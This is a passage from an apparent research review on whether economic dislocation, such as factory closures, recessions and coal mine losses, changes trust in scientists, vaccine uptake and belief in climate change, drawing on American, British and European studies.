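- Fox News, the conservative cable channel, gained 5.2 percentage points more of the cable news audience between 2004 and 2012. The margin of error is wide, from almost nothing to about 10 points. People did not watch more cable news overall.
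- Donations from left-wing donors to congressional candidates grew about 35% more between 2002 and 2010, and donations from right-wing donors about 23% more, though the second figure is less certain. There was no clear change among moderate donors.

Harder-hit districts were also more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in each election from 2010 to 2016, and conservative Republicans made the gains. The Republican share of the congressional vote, though, hardly rose and in some years fell. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where extra votes could change the result, while Democrats gained them in uncompetitive ones. In presidential elections between 2000 and 2016, more exposed counties moved further towards the Republican candidate.

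The effects also differed by race. Counties where most residents were white became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while counties where most were not became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats became less likely to be elected in both. Manufacturing layoffs were similarly associated with more support for Republican challengers among white voters than among voters of colour, and white people in areas with many layoffs were more likely to say the country was on the wrong track.

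Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, doubts that the job losses were large enough to cause a populist backlash on their own. AEI's *You Autor Know* puts the difference in factory jobs between two zones at four or five per 1,000 working-age people. Equitable Growth's figure, for a shock one standard deviation larger and with losses counted up to 2019, is 14 per 1,000. Even that leaves most people's jobs unaffected. If the politics of whole counties changed, people must have been reacting to losses around them as well as their own.

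These results don't measure whom people trust. Someone can vote for a conservative Republican because of tariffs, immigration or abortion and still follow their doctor's advice. The same shock also helped liberal Democrats in some counties, which would be hard to explain if the vote measured distrust of experts, since Democrats trust scientists more than other Americans do.

Voters can support a policy even when they accept economists' criticism of it. In a 2019 poll cited by Equitable Growth, 37% of Republican voters agreed that tariffs hurt the United States more than China, yet 80% favoured them, so at least some must have held both views.

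### Whom Americans blame when jobs go

Surveys measure confidence in institutions more directly than votes do. Stevenson and Wolfers studied American states from the 1970s to 2010. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point relative to the rest of the country, the share of people with confidence in big business fell by about 0.7 points. The effects on confidence in Congress were smaller and less consistent. The share who rated journalists' honesty above average rose by about 0.9 points. People in states with weak economies seem to have blamed employers, but they did not turn against every profession.

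Dellmuth (2026) measured confidence in the political system directly, using American data from 2002 to 2022. Confidence fell between 2010 and 2022 in places exposed to the tariffs that other countries imposed in retaliation against American ones. The American tariffs, which were supposed to help such places, did not reliably raise confidence. The loss of confidence came more from people's views of the wider economy than from their own finances. This fits the voting evidence, in which a fairly small number of lost jobs seems to have affected the views of many neighbours.

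Neither study covered trust in scientists, although one of Stevenson and Wolfers's sources, the General Social Survey, includes a question about Americans' confidence in the scientific community.

In 2016, Americans had more confidence in scientists than in major companies or the federal government. According to *Public perception of scientists*, 40% had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, compared with 18% for major companies, 13% for the executive branch of the federal government and 6% for Congress.

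### Deprived and rural areas in Britain

The best British evidence on place and trust concerns trust in politicians. McKay, Jennings and Stoker (2021) surveyed 1,634 adults in October 2017 for *Political Trust in the “Places That Don't Matter”*. They asked respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how much politicians care about "your area" and how much they care about "people like you". Two-thirds gave different answers to the two questions, so most people seem to distinguish how politicians treat their area from how politicians treat people like them.

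They matched each answer to the person's postcode district and looked at the share of residents who had routine jobs, had never worked or were long-term unemployed. This share ranges from 3% in one part of the City of London to 75% in Easterhouse, in Glasgow. Where it was one standard deviation higher, belief that politicians care about the area was 0.19 standard deviations lower. People in thinly populated districts also thought politicians cared less, but the effect was less than half as large.

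People in the two kinds of place had different complaints. The survey asked people how well off they thought their area was, and asked them to place it on a diagram of four rings, nearer to or further from the centre of society. Those in districts with many routine jobs thought their area was both poor and on the edge. Those in rural districts also placed their area towards the edge, but did not think it was poor. A new factory might therefore win back some trust in Easterhouse but not in a village in Northumberland.

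The survey has three limits that matter here.

1. It did not record education or social class. McKay and colleagues tried to make up for this by comparing people who gave the same answer about "people like you", on the reasoning that schooling and class should affect a person's view of the area only through that answer. The effect of place survived, but the reasoning is an assumption.

2. The share of routine jobs describes what people do now and not what the area has lost. A council estate beside a thriving city can score as high as a closed steel town. Jennings and Stoker had earlier found that people in Britain's economic "backwaters" were no more distrustful of politicians than people in cosmopolitan areas, though they were more hostile to immigration and the EU. The link between decline and distrust is therefore less settled in Britain than commentators often suppose.

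3. It asked whether politicians care, which is different from whether they are competent or honest. A resident could think that ministers care nothing for Easterhouse and still believe them about a flood.

### What Britons say about scientists

The research organization More in Common found in *Britain Talks Trust in Science* that 84% of Britons have at least some trust in science and only 2% have none. But just 34% trust it "a lot", compared with 63% in a 2020 survey. Although this 29-point fall is large, some of it may come from changes in method and timing, because the earlier survey interviewed 1,000 people by landline in the first autumn of the pandemic.

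More in Common sorts people into seven segments by their values and outlook. Trust is lowest in the two segments most inclined to "burn down" institutions instead of improving them. Even among the Sceptical Scrollers, the more distrustful of the two, only 30% have little or no trust in science, compared with 16% of the Dissenting Disruptors.

Sceptical people mostly doubt scientists' independence. Across Britain, 36% of people, and nearly half of Dissenting Disruptors, think that funders' interests ultimately shape what scientists study and conclude. About three in ten people, and 41% of Dissenting Disruptors, think that science has become too closely tied to political causes. A participant from Stevenage said she did not know whether researchers choose their subjects because people need the work done or because politicians want it.

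Distrust of politicians can spread to scientists who appear with them. Some people told More in Common that seeing scientists and politicians so closely associated during the pandemic had damaged their trust. The organization advises scientists to be careful about speaking alongside politicians, and governments to let scientists show their independence. If people judge scientists partly by their association with politicians, a warning delivered from a minister's podium could be less trusted in a place like Easterhouse.

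The segments are groups of people, not places, and the published findings do not separate former industrial areas from others. The most relevant findings are that people who are comfortable and satisfied with their lives trust science more, and that people who have had trouble getting care from the health service sometimes ask what medical advances have done for them. Economic decline could explain both findings, but so could class or age.

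### Schooling and party in American trust

The United States has clearer figures on who trusts scientists. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, an essay by Mills and St. Clair in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports results from a 2023 survey that asked whether people had confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. The party figures in the last row below come from AP-NORC's *Amidst the Pandemic, Confidence in the Scientific Community Becomes Increasingly Polarized* (2022). They count only people with "a great deal" of confidence, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

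| Comparison | More trusting | Less trusting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling, 2023 | Graduates, 84% | High school or less, 56% | 28 points |
| Religion, 2023 | General public, 69% | White evangelicals, 52% | 17 points |
| Party, 2021 | Democrats, 64% | Republicans, 34% | 30 points |

The gap by schooling is nearly 30 points among Democrats alone, so party differences do not fully explain it. But it may be specific to the United States, since Cologna and colleagues found hardly any gap by schooling in most countries.

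The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in scientists grew too late for the China shock to have caused it directly. Imports from China stopped surging around 2010, but the gap was still only 9 points in 2018 and reached 30 in 2021. Mills and St. Clair note that Republicans' trust fell by 10 points over those three years while Democrats' rose by 11. Factory closures can hardly explain the rise among Democrats.

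Mills and St. Clair also examine the argument, made by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, that distrust of scientists is a spillover from distrust of government. If it were, trust in the two should rise and fall together. But Republicans' trust in government rises under Republican presidents and falls under Democratic ones, while their trust in science has followed a different path. Mills and St. Clair do find that people who distrust science tend to have less trust in institutions generally. So the same people may distrust both, even though a fall in trust in one does not reliably lead to a fall in trust in the other.

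The essay's explanation is personal contact. Graduates tend to work with, live near or know people in expert professions, and these relationships make distant institutions easier to trust. Other Americans often encounter the same institutions only as a faceless power. A plant closure might make this worse if the town's engineers and chemists also leave, but the essay has no data on closures.

### Studies that link lost industry to trust in scientists

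Few studies test this link directly. *Economic Security and Manufacturing Output*, a conference paper from August 2026, comes closest. It compares North America, Western Europe and East Asia using World Values Survey data from 2010 to 2022, and reports that trust in science was more stable where manufacturing output stayed high, even after allowing for individuals' circumstances and politics. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

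The comparison is also between whole societies, and Japan and Taiwan differ from the United States in many ways besides manufacturing. The author argues that industrial output matters more for trust in science than industrial employment does. A plant that replaces half its workers with robots keeps up its output, so if the author is right, trust in science could hold steady in a country where many factory towns had lost their jobs.

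*Experiences matter* (Fairbrother, Mewes and colleagues, 2021) has the better design because it followed the same Americans between 2006 and 2014. It found that losing a job lowered people's trust in other people, which is different from trust in scientists.

Without a direct estimate, one can still calculate the gap in trust to expect from schooling alone. In a hypothetical former mill town, 15% of adults have degrees, compared with 40% in a city. If graduates trust scientists at the American rate of 84% and everyone else at 56%, then 60% of adults in the town trust scientists and 67% in the city. A pollster might easily attribute this 7-point gap to the mill's closure, although it comes entirely from the difference in education. The places the China shock hit hardest already had fewer graduates beforehand, so real comparisons between towns have the same problem.

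The effect of party is harder to separate out, because the shock changed how some people voted. Suppose that it turned 5 in every 100 residents from Democrats into Republicans, and that all of them took on their new party's typical view of scientists. If confidence in scientists were 30 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, confidence in the town would fall by 1.5 points. A study that compared only people of the same party would miss this effect of the closures. The effect would have appeared years after the factories closed, once the parties had moved apart over science.

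On present evidence, schooling and party explain much more of the American gap in trust in scientists than the loss of industry does, though how much they explain is less clear. *Realigning science, society and policy in uncertain times* reports that income, schooling, where people live and confidence in national institutions together explained only a minor part of the differences in trust in the largest worldwide survey of attitudes to science. Local history could therefore also matter, including a closure or a betrayal like the one in Libby, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

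Nobody has settled the matter, partly for practical reasons. Autor and his co-authors have a measure of the China shock for every commuting zone, and the General Social Survey has included questions about scientists for decades. But when the researchers wanted to track political beliefs by zone, they rejected that survey and two others because of their timing or small samples.

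## Covid vaccination among poor and distrustful people

Few researchers have asked people in former industrial towns whether they believe scientists, but Covid vaccination records show what people did when scientists recommended a vaccine. From December 2020, governments offered it free to adults, and millions declined. US officials recorded vaccination rates in almost every county. Covid vaccination is the best-documented case of people turning down expert advice, though researchers studying it paid far more attention to poverty and distrust than to lost industries.

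### Two risks in one decision

Advice to get vaccinated combines a warning that the disease is dangerous with a reassurance that the vaccine is safe. During the first lockdown, people who believed only the warning could protect themselves by staying at home, but to accept a vaccine they had to believe the reassurance too.

Suppose three people are deciding whether to get a vaccine that they all think works. The table gives the number of cases each would expect among 100,000 people like themselves.

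| | Serious illness without the vaccine | Serious harm from the vaccine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the warning and the reassurance | 500 | 1 | Accepts |
| Believes the warning, doubts the reassurance | 500 | 1,000 | Refuses |
| Doubts the warning, believes the reassurance | 1 | 1 | Sees no point |

The person in the middle row accepts everything scientists said about the disease. This person and the one in the bottom row have the same vaccination record, so a low vaccination rate in a poor town doesn't prove that people there disbelieved the warning.

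*From Anti-Vax Intentions to Vaccination* (Galasso, Pons and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier research that identified three obstacles to vaccination: people may think the disease is no great threat to them, lack confidence in the vaccine, or find it hard to get. Poor people who trust everyone involved may still find the vaccine hard to get, for example because they can't take time off for an appointment.

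Galasso and colleagues surveyed 6,379 adults in nine rich countries in December 2020, before most vaccination campaigns began, and again in the summer of 2021. People who said in December that they were unlikely to have the vaccine thought they were less likely than others to catch Covid or become seriously ill from it. They were also less willing than others to accept health risks, and those least willing to accept them were the least likely to have been vaccinated by summer. Galasso and colleagues suggest that these most cautious people feared the side effects more than the disease. Refusers as a group therefore seem to have doubted both the warnings about Covid and the assurances that the vaccine was safe.

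### Europeans in financial difficulty

Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, used an online survey of more than 35,000 people in the European Union, conducted between 12 February and 1 April 2021. Of these, 25.5% were hesitant, meaning they said they were rather or very unlikely to take the vaccine when it became available to them. Respondents also rated their trust in science, government, the health system and other bodies from 1 to 10.

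Trust in science predicted willingness to be vaccinated better than any other kind of trust. Each extra point of trust in science was associated with about 3 percentage points less hesitancy. A rise of one standard deviation, about 2.5 points, would correspond to a fall in hesitancy from 25.5% to roughly 19%. People who struggled to make ends meet tended to trust science, government and the health system less. They were also more hesitant than better-off people with the same level of trust, so lack of trust does not fully explain their reluctance.

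Among people in financial difficulty, vaccine hesitancy was about 25 percentage points higher for those with low trust in science than for those with high trust. The gap among all respondents was a little over 20 points. Many people who were short of money were therefore willing to be vaccinated, and trust in science was a good predictor of which ones.

While the survey was running, Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March after reports of rare blood clots, and 17 EU countries had done so by 16 March. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Carrieri and colleagues compared answers week by week and found that hesitancy rose by about 4 points in the week after the suspensions, then mostly fell back. Among people in financial difficulty, the gap in hesitancy between those with low and high trust in science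 widened from about 25 points to about 30.

The suspension was also an official warning, this time about the vaccine, and distrustful people responded to it more than trusting people did. Hesitancy barely changed among the third of people in each country who trusted science most. It rose by over 8 points more among everyone else than in that group, almost entirely because more people said they feared the vaccine. Among distrustful people, only those with less education became more hesitant.

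The reasons people gave also help separate the two risks. Trust in science was more closely linked to fear of the vaccine than to other reasons for refusing, such as thinking that the danger of Covid was exaggerated or that the disease did not exist. Doubts about the disease mattered more among people who relied on social media for news, and explained much of the hesitancy among people in financial difficulty who had high trust in social media. Carrieri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, someone who thinks governments use vaccines to track people fears the injection because of a conspiracy belief.

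The survey recruited people partly through social media advertisements, so the answers may not be fully representative, even after weighting by age, sex, education and type of area. Different people answered each week, so the survey could not directly show whether anyone changed their mind. Respondents reported whether they had trouble making ends meet, which can happen in a thriving city or because of the pandemic itself, but they were not asked whether their town had lost an industry.

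### Distressed and prosperous American communities

Krasner, Harmon and colleagues (2024), in *Community Level Correlates of COVID-19 Booster Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States*, come closer to measuring economic dislocation because they compare places. They surveyed 2,138 American adults in July 2021 and matched each one's postcode to the Distressed Communities Index, which ranks places by seven measures of hardship, including recent changes in the number of jobs and businesses. The table compares the most prosperous fifth of places with the most distressed fifth.

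| | Prosperous | Distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Did not intend to have a booster | 34% | 43% |
| Trusted Covid vaccine information "a lot" | 38% | 27% |
| Trusted it "not at all" | 8% | 13% |
| Had a degree | 50% | 31% |
| Republican | 29% | 24% |
| Average age | 50 | 40 |

People in distressed places were more reluctant to be vaccinated and less trusting, but only one in eight had no trust at all in vaccine information. A rough calculation from the survey's estimates suggests that age alone could account for about half of the gap. Older people are at greater risk from Covid and were keener on boosters, and residents of distressed places were ten years younger on average. Party does not explain the gap, because distressed places had slightly fewer Republicans.

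After Krasner and colleagues controlled for age, education, income, party, region and several other factors, a community's level of distress no longer predicted whether its residents wanted a booster. This is weaker evidence against an effect of place than it seems, for two reasons.

The study also adjusted for whether people had already had their first doses, which was by far the strongest predictor. If living in a distressed place had put people off the first doses, this adjustment would have hidden most of the effect. The margin of error is wide enough to include nearly the whole original gap between a typical distressed place and a typical prosperous one. It looks tiny only because it is given for a single point on the 0-to-100 index, and about 80 points separate the two.

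Respondents also answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether residents of a distressed place became reluctant after its economy declined, had always been reluctant, or were already reluctant when they moved there. The index combines recent job losses with long-standing poverty. Boosters were not yet authorized in the United States in July 2021, so respondents were describing what they might do.

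### What earlier distrust predicted

Studies that follow the same people over time can at least show that distrust came before refusal. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions* (Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 such studies from rich countries. It covers attitudes that often accompany populism, above all distrust of governments, scientists, doctors and the media. Twelve of the studies dealt with Covid vaccination, and in all 12, people who distrusted at least one of these groups were less likely to want the vaccine or to get it.

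Which group people distrusted mattered a good deal. Several studies in the review found that trust in doctors was a better guide than trust in politicians:

- Paul and colleagues followed 633 British people from ethnic minorities. Those with little confidence in the health service were much more likely to refuse the vaccine, while low confidence in the government made no detectable difference.
- Viskupič and colleagues followed 211 voters aged 65 or over in South Dakota. Their estimates put the chance of having a booster at 69% for someone with fairly low trust in doctors and 98% for someone with complete trust. The link with trust in government was unclear.
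- Stasiuk and colleagues questioned 400 Polish adults in February 2018, two years before the pandemic. Trust in doctors then predicted people's attitudes to the Covid vaccine at the end of 2020, but the review reports no significant link for trust in science.

The first two studies were too small to rule out an effect of trust in government, but they suggest that people who no longer trust politicians may still take a doctor's advice.

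A much larger French study by Spire and colleagues followed 80,906 adults from November 2020 to July 2021. Among those who were undecided about the vaccine at the start, people who came to trust the government were about as likely to be vaccinated by July as people who had trusted it all along. People who lost their trust were less likely to be vaccinated than people who had never trusted it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the experience of a community that loses confidence in its government. But people's views of the government and the vaccine could both change over the same eight months, so a good or bad experience of the vaccination campaign may have changed their trust.

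In the nine-country survey, trust in scientists predicted Covid vaccination more strongly in some countries than in others. Galasso and colleagues compared people who had been equally willing to have the vaccine in December 2020. In Britain and the United States, those with complete trust in scientists were about 9 percentage points more likely to have had it by the following summer than those with none. The difference was about 8 points in Australia and New Zealand, and less than 1 point in the five EU countries, where it could easily have been zero.

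In the EU countries, people who trusted scientists were more willing to be vaccinated, as Carrieri and colleagues also found, but trust did not predict who would later act differently from their stated intention. Conway-Moore and colleagues suggest that distrust of scientists may do more damage in countries with more inequality and less social cohesion. That is possible, but the survey compares only three groups of countries, which also differed in when they began vaccinating, how many people had died and how politicians talked about the vaccine.

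Early refusal was often temporary. Among people who had said in December that they were unlikely to get the vaccine, 51% in the EU countries and 42% in Britain and the United States had been vaccinated by the summer. In Australia and New Zealand, where campaigns started later, only 10% had. About a third of those who had said they were "not at all likely" to get it were vaccinated by then.

In December 2020, Galasso and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they showed randomly chosen respondents a short message in favour of vaccination. A message about avoiding infection oneself had no clear effect, but messages about protecting other people, the country's health or its economy raised vaccination six months later by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The message about the economy, which mentioned reducing unemployment, worked best in Britain and the United States. These effects are surprisingly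 large for a sentence or two read half a year earlier, and two of the three are only weakly significant. The experiment was not designed to test whether people who distrusted scientists responded as much as those who trusted them.

Conway-Moore and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on Covid vaccination as low, partly because their method starts all non-experimental studies at that level. The studies show that distrust came before refusal, but they cannot establish that it caused the refusal, because people who distrust the government may also be younger, less worried about their health or more exposed to a particular party's messages.

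### Trump, the Republican Party and older local traits

American studies offer the clearest evidence that people take their cue from political leaders. In one study in the review, Latkin and colleagues asked 492 American adults in March 2020 about their trust in several sources of information. By June 2021, people who had trusted their state's health department were more likely to be vaccinated, and people who had trusted Trump's White House were less likely to be. If half of those who did not trust Trump's White House were vaccinated, the estimate implies that only about 30% of those who did trust it were.

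These people had high political trust, and it made them less likely to follow scientific advice, so a general measure of trust in government would have given the wrong prediction for them. Wagner and colleagues found a similar split in Detroit, a city that has lost much of its car industry. In October 2020, trust in government health officials predicted higher vaccination among black residents and lower vaccination among white residents. Trust in one's own healthcare provider predicted higher vaccination in both groups. Both groups lived in the city that lost the industry, so that loss can't by itself explain why trust in officials had opposite associations with vaccination.

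Jung and Lee (2021), in *Trump vs. the GOP*, examined whether low vaccination came from support for Trump, support for the Republican Party or local traits that predated both. They compared counties' vaccination rates with their 2016 votes. Many states had presidential and Senate races on the same ballot, so the difference between the two Republican candidates' vote shares gives a measure of Trump's personal support. For each percentage point by which Trump outperformed the Republican Senate candidate, the share of adults fully vaccinated was about half a point lower.

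To test whether older local traits explained the link between Trump's vote and lower vaccination, Jung and Lee repeated the comparison with the 2012 election, when Mitt Romney was the Republican candidate for president. After adjusting for differences such as income and education, they found that counties where Romney had done better than the Senate candidate did not have lower vaccination in 2021. Adjusting for usual flu vaccination rates also hardly changed the link with Trump's vote, though it should have weakened it if the counties that favoured Trump had always been suspicious of vaccines.

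They also used the popularity of the word "American" compared with "United States" in 2014 Google searches as an instrument for Trump's vote. They reasoned that it reflects an attachment to national identity that later attracted people to Trump in particular. It predicted his vote across 205 metropolitan areas, and the areas where it predicted more support for him had lower vaccination rates. The comparison with 2012 is easier to interpret, because people also type "American" when they are looking for an airline or a television programme, and places with a strong sense of national identity may differ in other ways that affect vaccination.

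Experiments suggest that leaders can change people's minds about vaccines. Before the pandemic, Hornsey and colleagues showed some Trump voters his anti-vaccine social media posts and others his posts about golf. Those who saw the vaccine posts became more worried about vaccination. According to Conway-Moore and colleagues, later studies found that Trump's endorsement of the Covid vaccine in 2021 had a positive effect on Republicans. Party loyalty seems to have made people more or less favorable to vaccines, depending on what the leader said.

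However, lost industry may have affected vaccination partly through party, since the China shock moved exposed counties towards Republican presidential candidates. If a factory closure turned 2 voters in every 100 towards Trump, and Jung and Lee's estimate applied to them, the county's vaccination rate would be about 1 percentage point lower. To isolate Trump's effect, Jung and Lee controlled for the change in each county's share of manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2014, which also removes part of any effect that lost factories had on vaccination in other ways.

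### Distrust created by a regime

Vaccine distrust can also have a political origin that has little to do with the local economy. Costa-Font, Garcia-Hombrados and Nicińska (2023), in *The institutional origins of vaccines distrust*, used a 2018 survey of attitudes to science in 122 countries to study people who had lived under Soviet communism. They calculated how many years each person had lived under such a regime from that person's country and year of birth. They then compared people of different ages within each country, allowing for age differences in attitudes that exist everywhere.

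People who had lived under Soviet communism had about 2% less trust that vaccines are safe and effective, which is at most a tenth of a point on the survey's five-point scale. The effect increased with the number of years they had lived under the regime. They also had less trust in their government, in medical advice from the government and doctors, and in their neighbours. The effect on trust in government was twice as large as the effect on trust in neighbours.

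One possible reason is how these communist regimes ran vaccination. They were often good at it, and Czechoslovakia was among the first countries to eliminate polio. But the campaigns were compulsory and almost military in style, and people began to question them after communism fell. Such distrust would be a reasonable response to how the state had treated people, even though the vaccines had worked.

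Boese-Schlosser, Bayerlein and colleagues, in *Trust Issues?*, studied Covid vaccination in 33 European countries and also found that people who had lived under autocracy were more hesitant. They attribute this to scepticism specifically about what governments do, not to a general lack of trust. Costa-Font and colleagues, by contrast, found lower trust in neighbours and doctors as well. The 2018 survey they used predates Covid and measured attitudes to vaccines in general.

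In the former Soviet countries, the effects of politics also cannot be completely separated from those of economic dislocation. When communism ended, many state factories closed, and unemployment appeared where there had officially been none. Costa-Font and colleagues argue that the upheaval of the 1990s does not explain their results, because distrust increased with years spent under the regime. But the people who had spent the most years under it were also already working when the factories closed. Someone born in 1950 lived under communism for about 40 years and then faced the collapse in mid-career, while someone born in 1985 lived under it for only a few years and was still at school when it ended.

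### Unemployment and the missing test

Studies of unemployment and vaccination have produced contradictory results. *An Epidemiologic Analysis of Associations between County-Level Per Capita Income, Unemployment Rate* covered 2,857 American counties from January to July 2021 and found higher vaccination rates where unemployment was higher, though the pattern differed with a county's racial and ethnic make-up. *A Study Examining the Impact of County-Level Demographic, Socioeconomic, and Political Affiliation* found that Indiana counties with higher unemployment had lower vaccination rates throughout the first year. The Indiana researchers note that Guo and colleagues had found the same negative link in mostly white counties elsewhere. They also suggest that unemployment might sometimes raise vaccination because the vaccine was free and could make it easier to return to work.

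Unemployment in 2021 partly reflected lockdowns, which had temporarily closed hotels and restaurants, so a busy tourist city could have had a higher rate than a town that lost its steelworks in 1985.

Rules about vaccination complicate comparisons between individuals as well. *Socioeconomic determinants of protective behaviors and contact patterns in the post-COVID-19 pandemic* reports an Italian survey in which the odds of being vaccinated against Covid were more than twice as high for employed people as for unemployed people. Italy had required health workers to have the vaccine and had barred unvaccinated people from many indoor public places, so people with jobs may have had more reason to comply. The survey found no such link between employment and flu vaccination, which those rules did not cover. The gap in Covid vaccination therefore probably has more to do with the rules than with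 unemployed people's trust in vaccines.

These studies compare poor people with better-off people, distressed places with prosperous ones, or distrustful people with trusting ones, so none shows that an economic shock by itself lowered vaccination. A direct test would relate vaccination in 2021 to a measure of how vulnerable each place was to an earlier shock, such as the size of its construction industry before 2008 or its exposure to Chinese imports. It would also need vaccination records from before the shock.

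Economic shocks would probably have only a small effect on vaccine hesitancy through trust. The 2008 crisis lowered trust in institutions by roughly a third of a standard deviation more in the most exposed European region than in the least exposed. Nobody has shown that an economic shock lowered trust in science by that much. If one did, and if the link Carrieri and colleagues found between trust and hesitancy is entirely causal, hesitancy in the hardest-hit region would be only about 2 percentage points higher.

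## Climate change: recessions and coal counties

Climate change is a good test of whether people resist warnings that threaten their livelihood, because the usual remedy is to stop burning coal, and some places depend on coal for their income. Covid vaccination was a much smaller burden, since for most people it meant an hour of their time and a sore arm. American pollsters have also asked about climate change often enough since 2006 for researchers to see what happened to belief when a recession came and when mines shut.

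### Did the recession lower belief in climate change?

Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% to 57%. Unemployment doubled over the same months. In *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, Kahn and Kotchen (2010) looked for a connection in three kinds of data.

- **Google searches** by state, from 2004 to early 2010. When unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". The drop in searches for global warming was larger in states that leaned Democratic, perhaps because Republicans had less concern to lose.
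- **A national survey** of 2,189 adults in October 2008 and 1,001 others around the new year of 2010. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state, residents were 3.4 points less likely to think global warming was happening. Those who still thought so were less sure of it, and people were less keen on regulating carbon dioxide.
- **Eleven monthly polls in California** in 2008 and 2009, which asked for the most important issue facing the state. Fewer than 2% chose the environment, and a rise of about 3 points in a county's unemployment cut that small share by more than half.

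Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, also concluded from more than thirty years of polling that economic insecurity was a likelier cause of the fall in belief than a loss of trust in climate science, which some commentators had blamed. They thought that European surveys supported this conclusion and expected belief to recover once the job market did. Benegal (2017), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, used surveys from 2006 to 2014 and found more denial of human-caused climate change where local unemployment had risen and among people who felt economically at risk. This held for both Democrats and Republicans, although Republicans and conservatives were much less likely to believe in human-caused climate change to begin with.

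Even if unemployment does lower belief in this way, distrust need not be the reason. Kahn and Kotchen suggest that people who fear for their jobs focus on the next few months and think less about a distant and uncertain threat. News coverage also changed. From the autumn of 2008, American television spent far more time on unemployment than on global warming. People who hear a warning less often may believe it less firmly without trusting scientists any less.

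The survey estimate is also suspiciously large. Average unemployment among the people surveyed rose from 6.3% to 9.9%. If each point of unemployment lowers belief by 3.4 points, that rise would lower belief by about 12 points, nearly the whole fall in the Pew polls.

| | Unemployment | Believe in warming |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-hit state | 5% → 9% | 70% → 58% |
| Mildly hit state | 5% → 7% | 70% → 59% |

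Unemployment rose 2 points more in the hard-hit state than in the other, but belief fell only 1 point more. By that comparison, each point of unemployment lowers belief by half a point, and the other 10 points of the fall happened in both states for some other reason. Attributing the whole fall between the two dates to unemployment would make each point of unemployment seem to lower belief by about 3.5 points.

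Kahn and Kotchen made this more careful comparison by controlling for the survey date. The link between unemployment and belief was still negative but no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to unemployment having risen by similar amounts in most states, which left little difference to measure. The California result lost its significance in the same way. The Google result is more robust because it compares states within the same month, but searches measure interest in global warming, not belief in it.

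Other events between the two surveys could have lowered belief across the country. A Democratic president took office, the House of Representatives passed a climate bill that nearly all Republicans opposed, and hackers published emails stolen from climate researchers.

### Asking the same people twice

In *Public opinion on climate change*, Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) interviewed the same 1,043 Americans in October 2008 and again in 2011, the first time anyone had followed individuals' climate attitudes in this way. They asked people how the recession had affected them and matched the answers to local records of employment and house prices.

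Mildenberger and Leiserowitz found little evidence that people whose own finances or local economy had worsened became less likely to believe that climate change was happening. Nor did these people give climate policy a lower priority. Belief fell instead with changes in what political leaders were telling people. They measured these changes using information such as the environmental voting record of each person's representative in Congress and whether that representative had joined the Tea Party caucus, a group of conservative Republicans. They also cite Krosnick and MacInnis, who found that climate opinion changed no differently between 2010 and 2012 in states that the recession had hit hard than in other states.

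More than half of the people who completed the panel's 2008 interviews did not take part in 2011, though the result held when the researchers allowed for this. Comparing each person only with their earlier self also ignores much of the information in a survey, so it can miss a small effect.

The studies disagree mostly because they treat the nationwide fall in belief differently. Kahn and Kotchen's survey estimate counts it as an effect of unemployment, while a study that compares people who fared badly with people who fared well excludes it, because belief fell in both groups. The recession could still have caused part of the nationwide fall. People with secure jobs read the same grim news as everyone else, and the research on confidence in institutions found that national unemployment seems to matter more than local unemployment. But the only national recession in these years coincided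 with a change of president and a bitter fight over climate law, so the polls cannot separate their effects.

The local comparison is the relevant one for dislocated communities, and the panel is better designed to make it. If losing jobs made people doubt climate scientists, those who lost most should have changed their minds most, but Mildenberger and Leiserowitz did not find that. Benegal's results suggest otherwise, but he compared different people at different times, so some of the difference could come from changes in who lived in a place or answered the survey.

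A bad economy may reduce people's support for climate policy more than their belief in climate change. In a British survey experiment, people who saw the economy as poor or middling were less supportive of urgent climate action when earlier questions had brought that view to mind, but their belief in human-caused climate change stayed the same. The effect on policy support also has limits. Kahn and Kotchen mention a California ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell below 5.5%. Voters rejected it in November 2010, when unemployment there was above 12%.

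### Coal counties that lost their mines

Most people who lose their jobs in a recession have no particular reason to doubt climate science, but coal miners do. In *Facing the Hard Truth*, Campa and Szucs (2026) asked what happens to belief in climate change when a county stops depending on coal.

The researchers started with the 84 American counties that had more than 300 mining jobs in 2012. By 2020, 48 of these counties had lost at least half of those jobs. The researchers measured beliefs with the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that included the same question about climate change in most years from 2006 to 2012 and again in 2022. Respondents counted as believers if they chose either of the two answers that accept the evidence and call for action.

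In 2012, 49% of respondents in the counties that were about to lose their mines believed in climate change, compared with 52% in the other coal counties. Ten years later the order had reversed. Among people of similar age, schooling, income and party, those in the counties with layoffs went from 3 points less likely to believe to 6 points more likely. Using a difference in differences, Campa and Szucs estimate that belief rose about 10 points more in the counties with layoffs than in the other coal counties.

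They then made the same kind of comparison for counties where a manufacturing industry had mass layoffs, and for other political opinions in the coal counties. The standard error in the table measures how far chance could have moved an estimate. Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance.

| What changed after mass layoffs | Extra change, in points | Standard error |
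|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, coal counties | +10 | 5 |
| Belief in climate change, manufacturing counties | +2 | 2 |
| Identifying as Republican, coal counties | +6 | 6 |
| Supporting abortion as a personal choice, coal counties | +3 | 5 |
| Supporting more gun control, coal counties | +2 | 5 |

So losing a local industry did not generally make people more accepting of climate change, and coal counties did not move left on every issue. Something specific to coal and climate seems to have changed.

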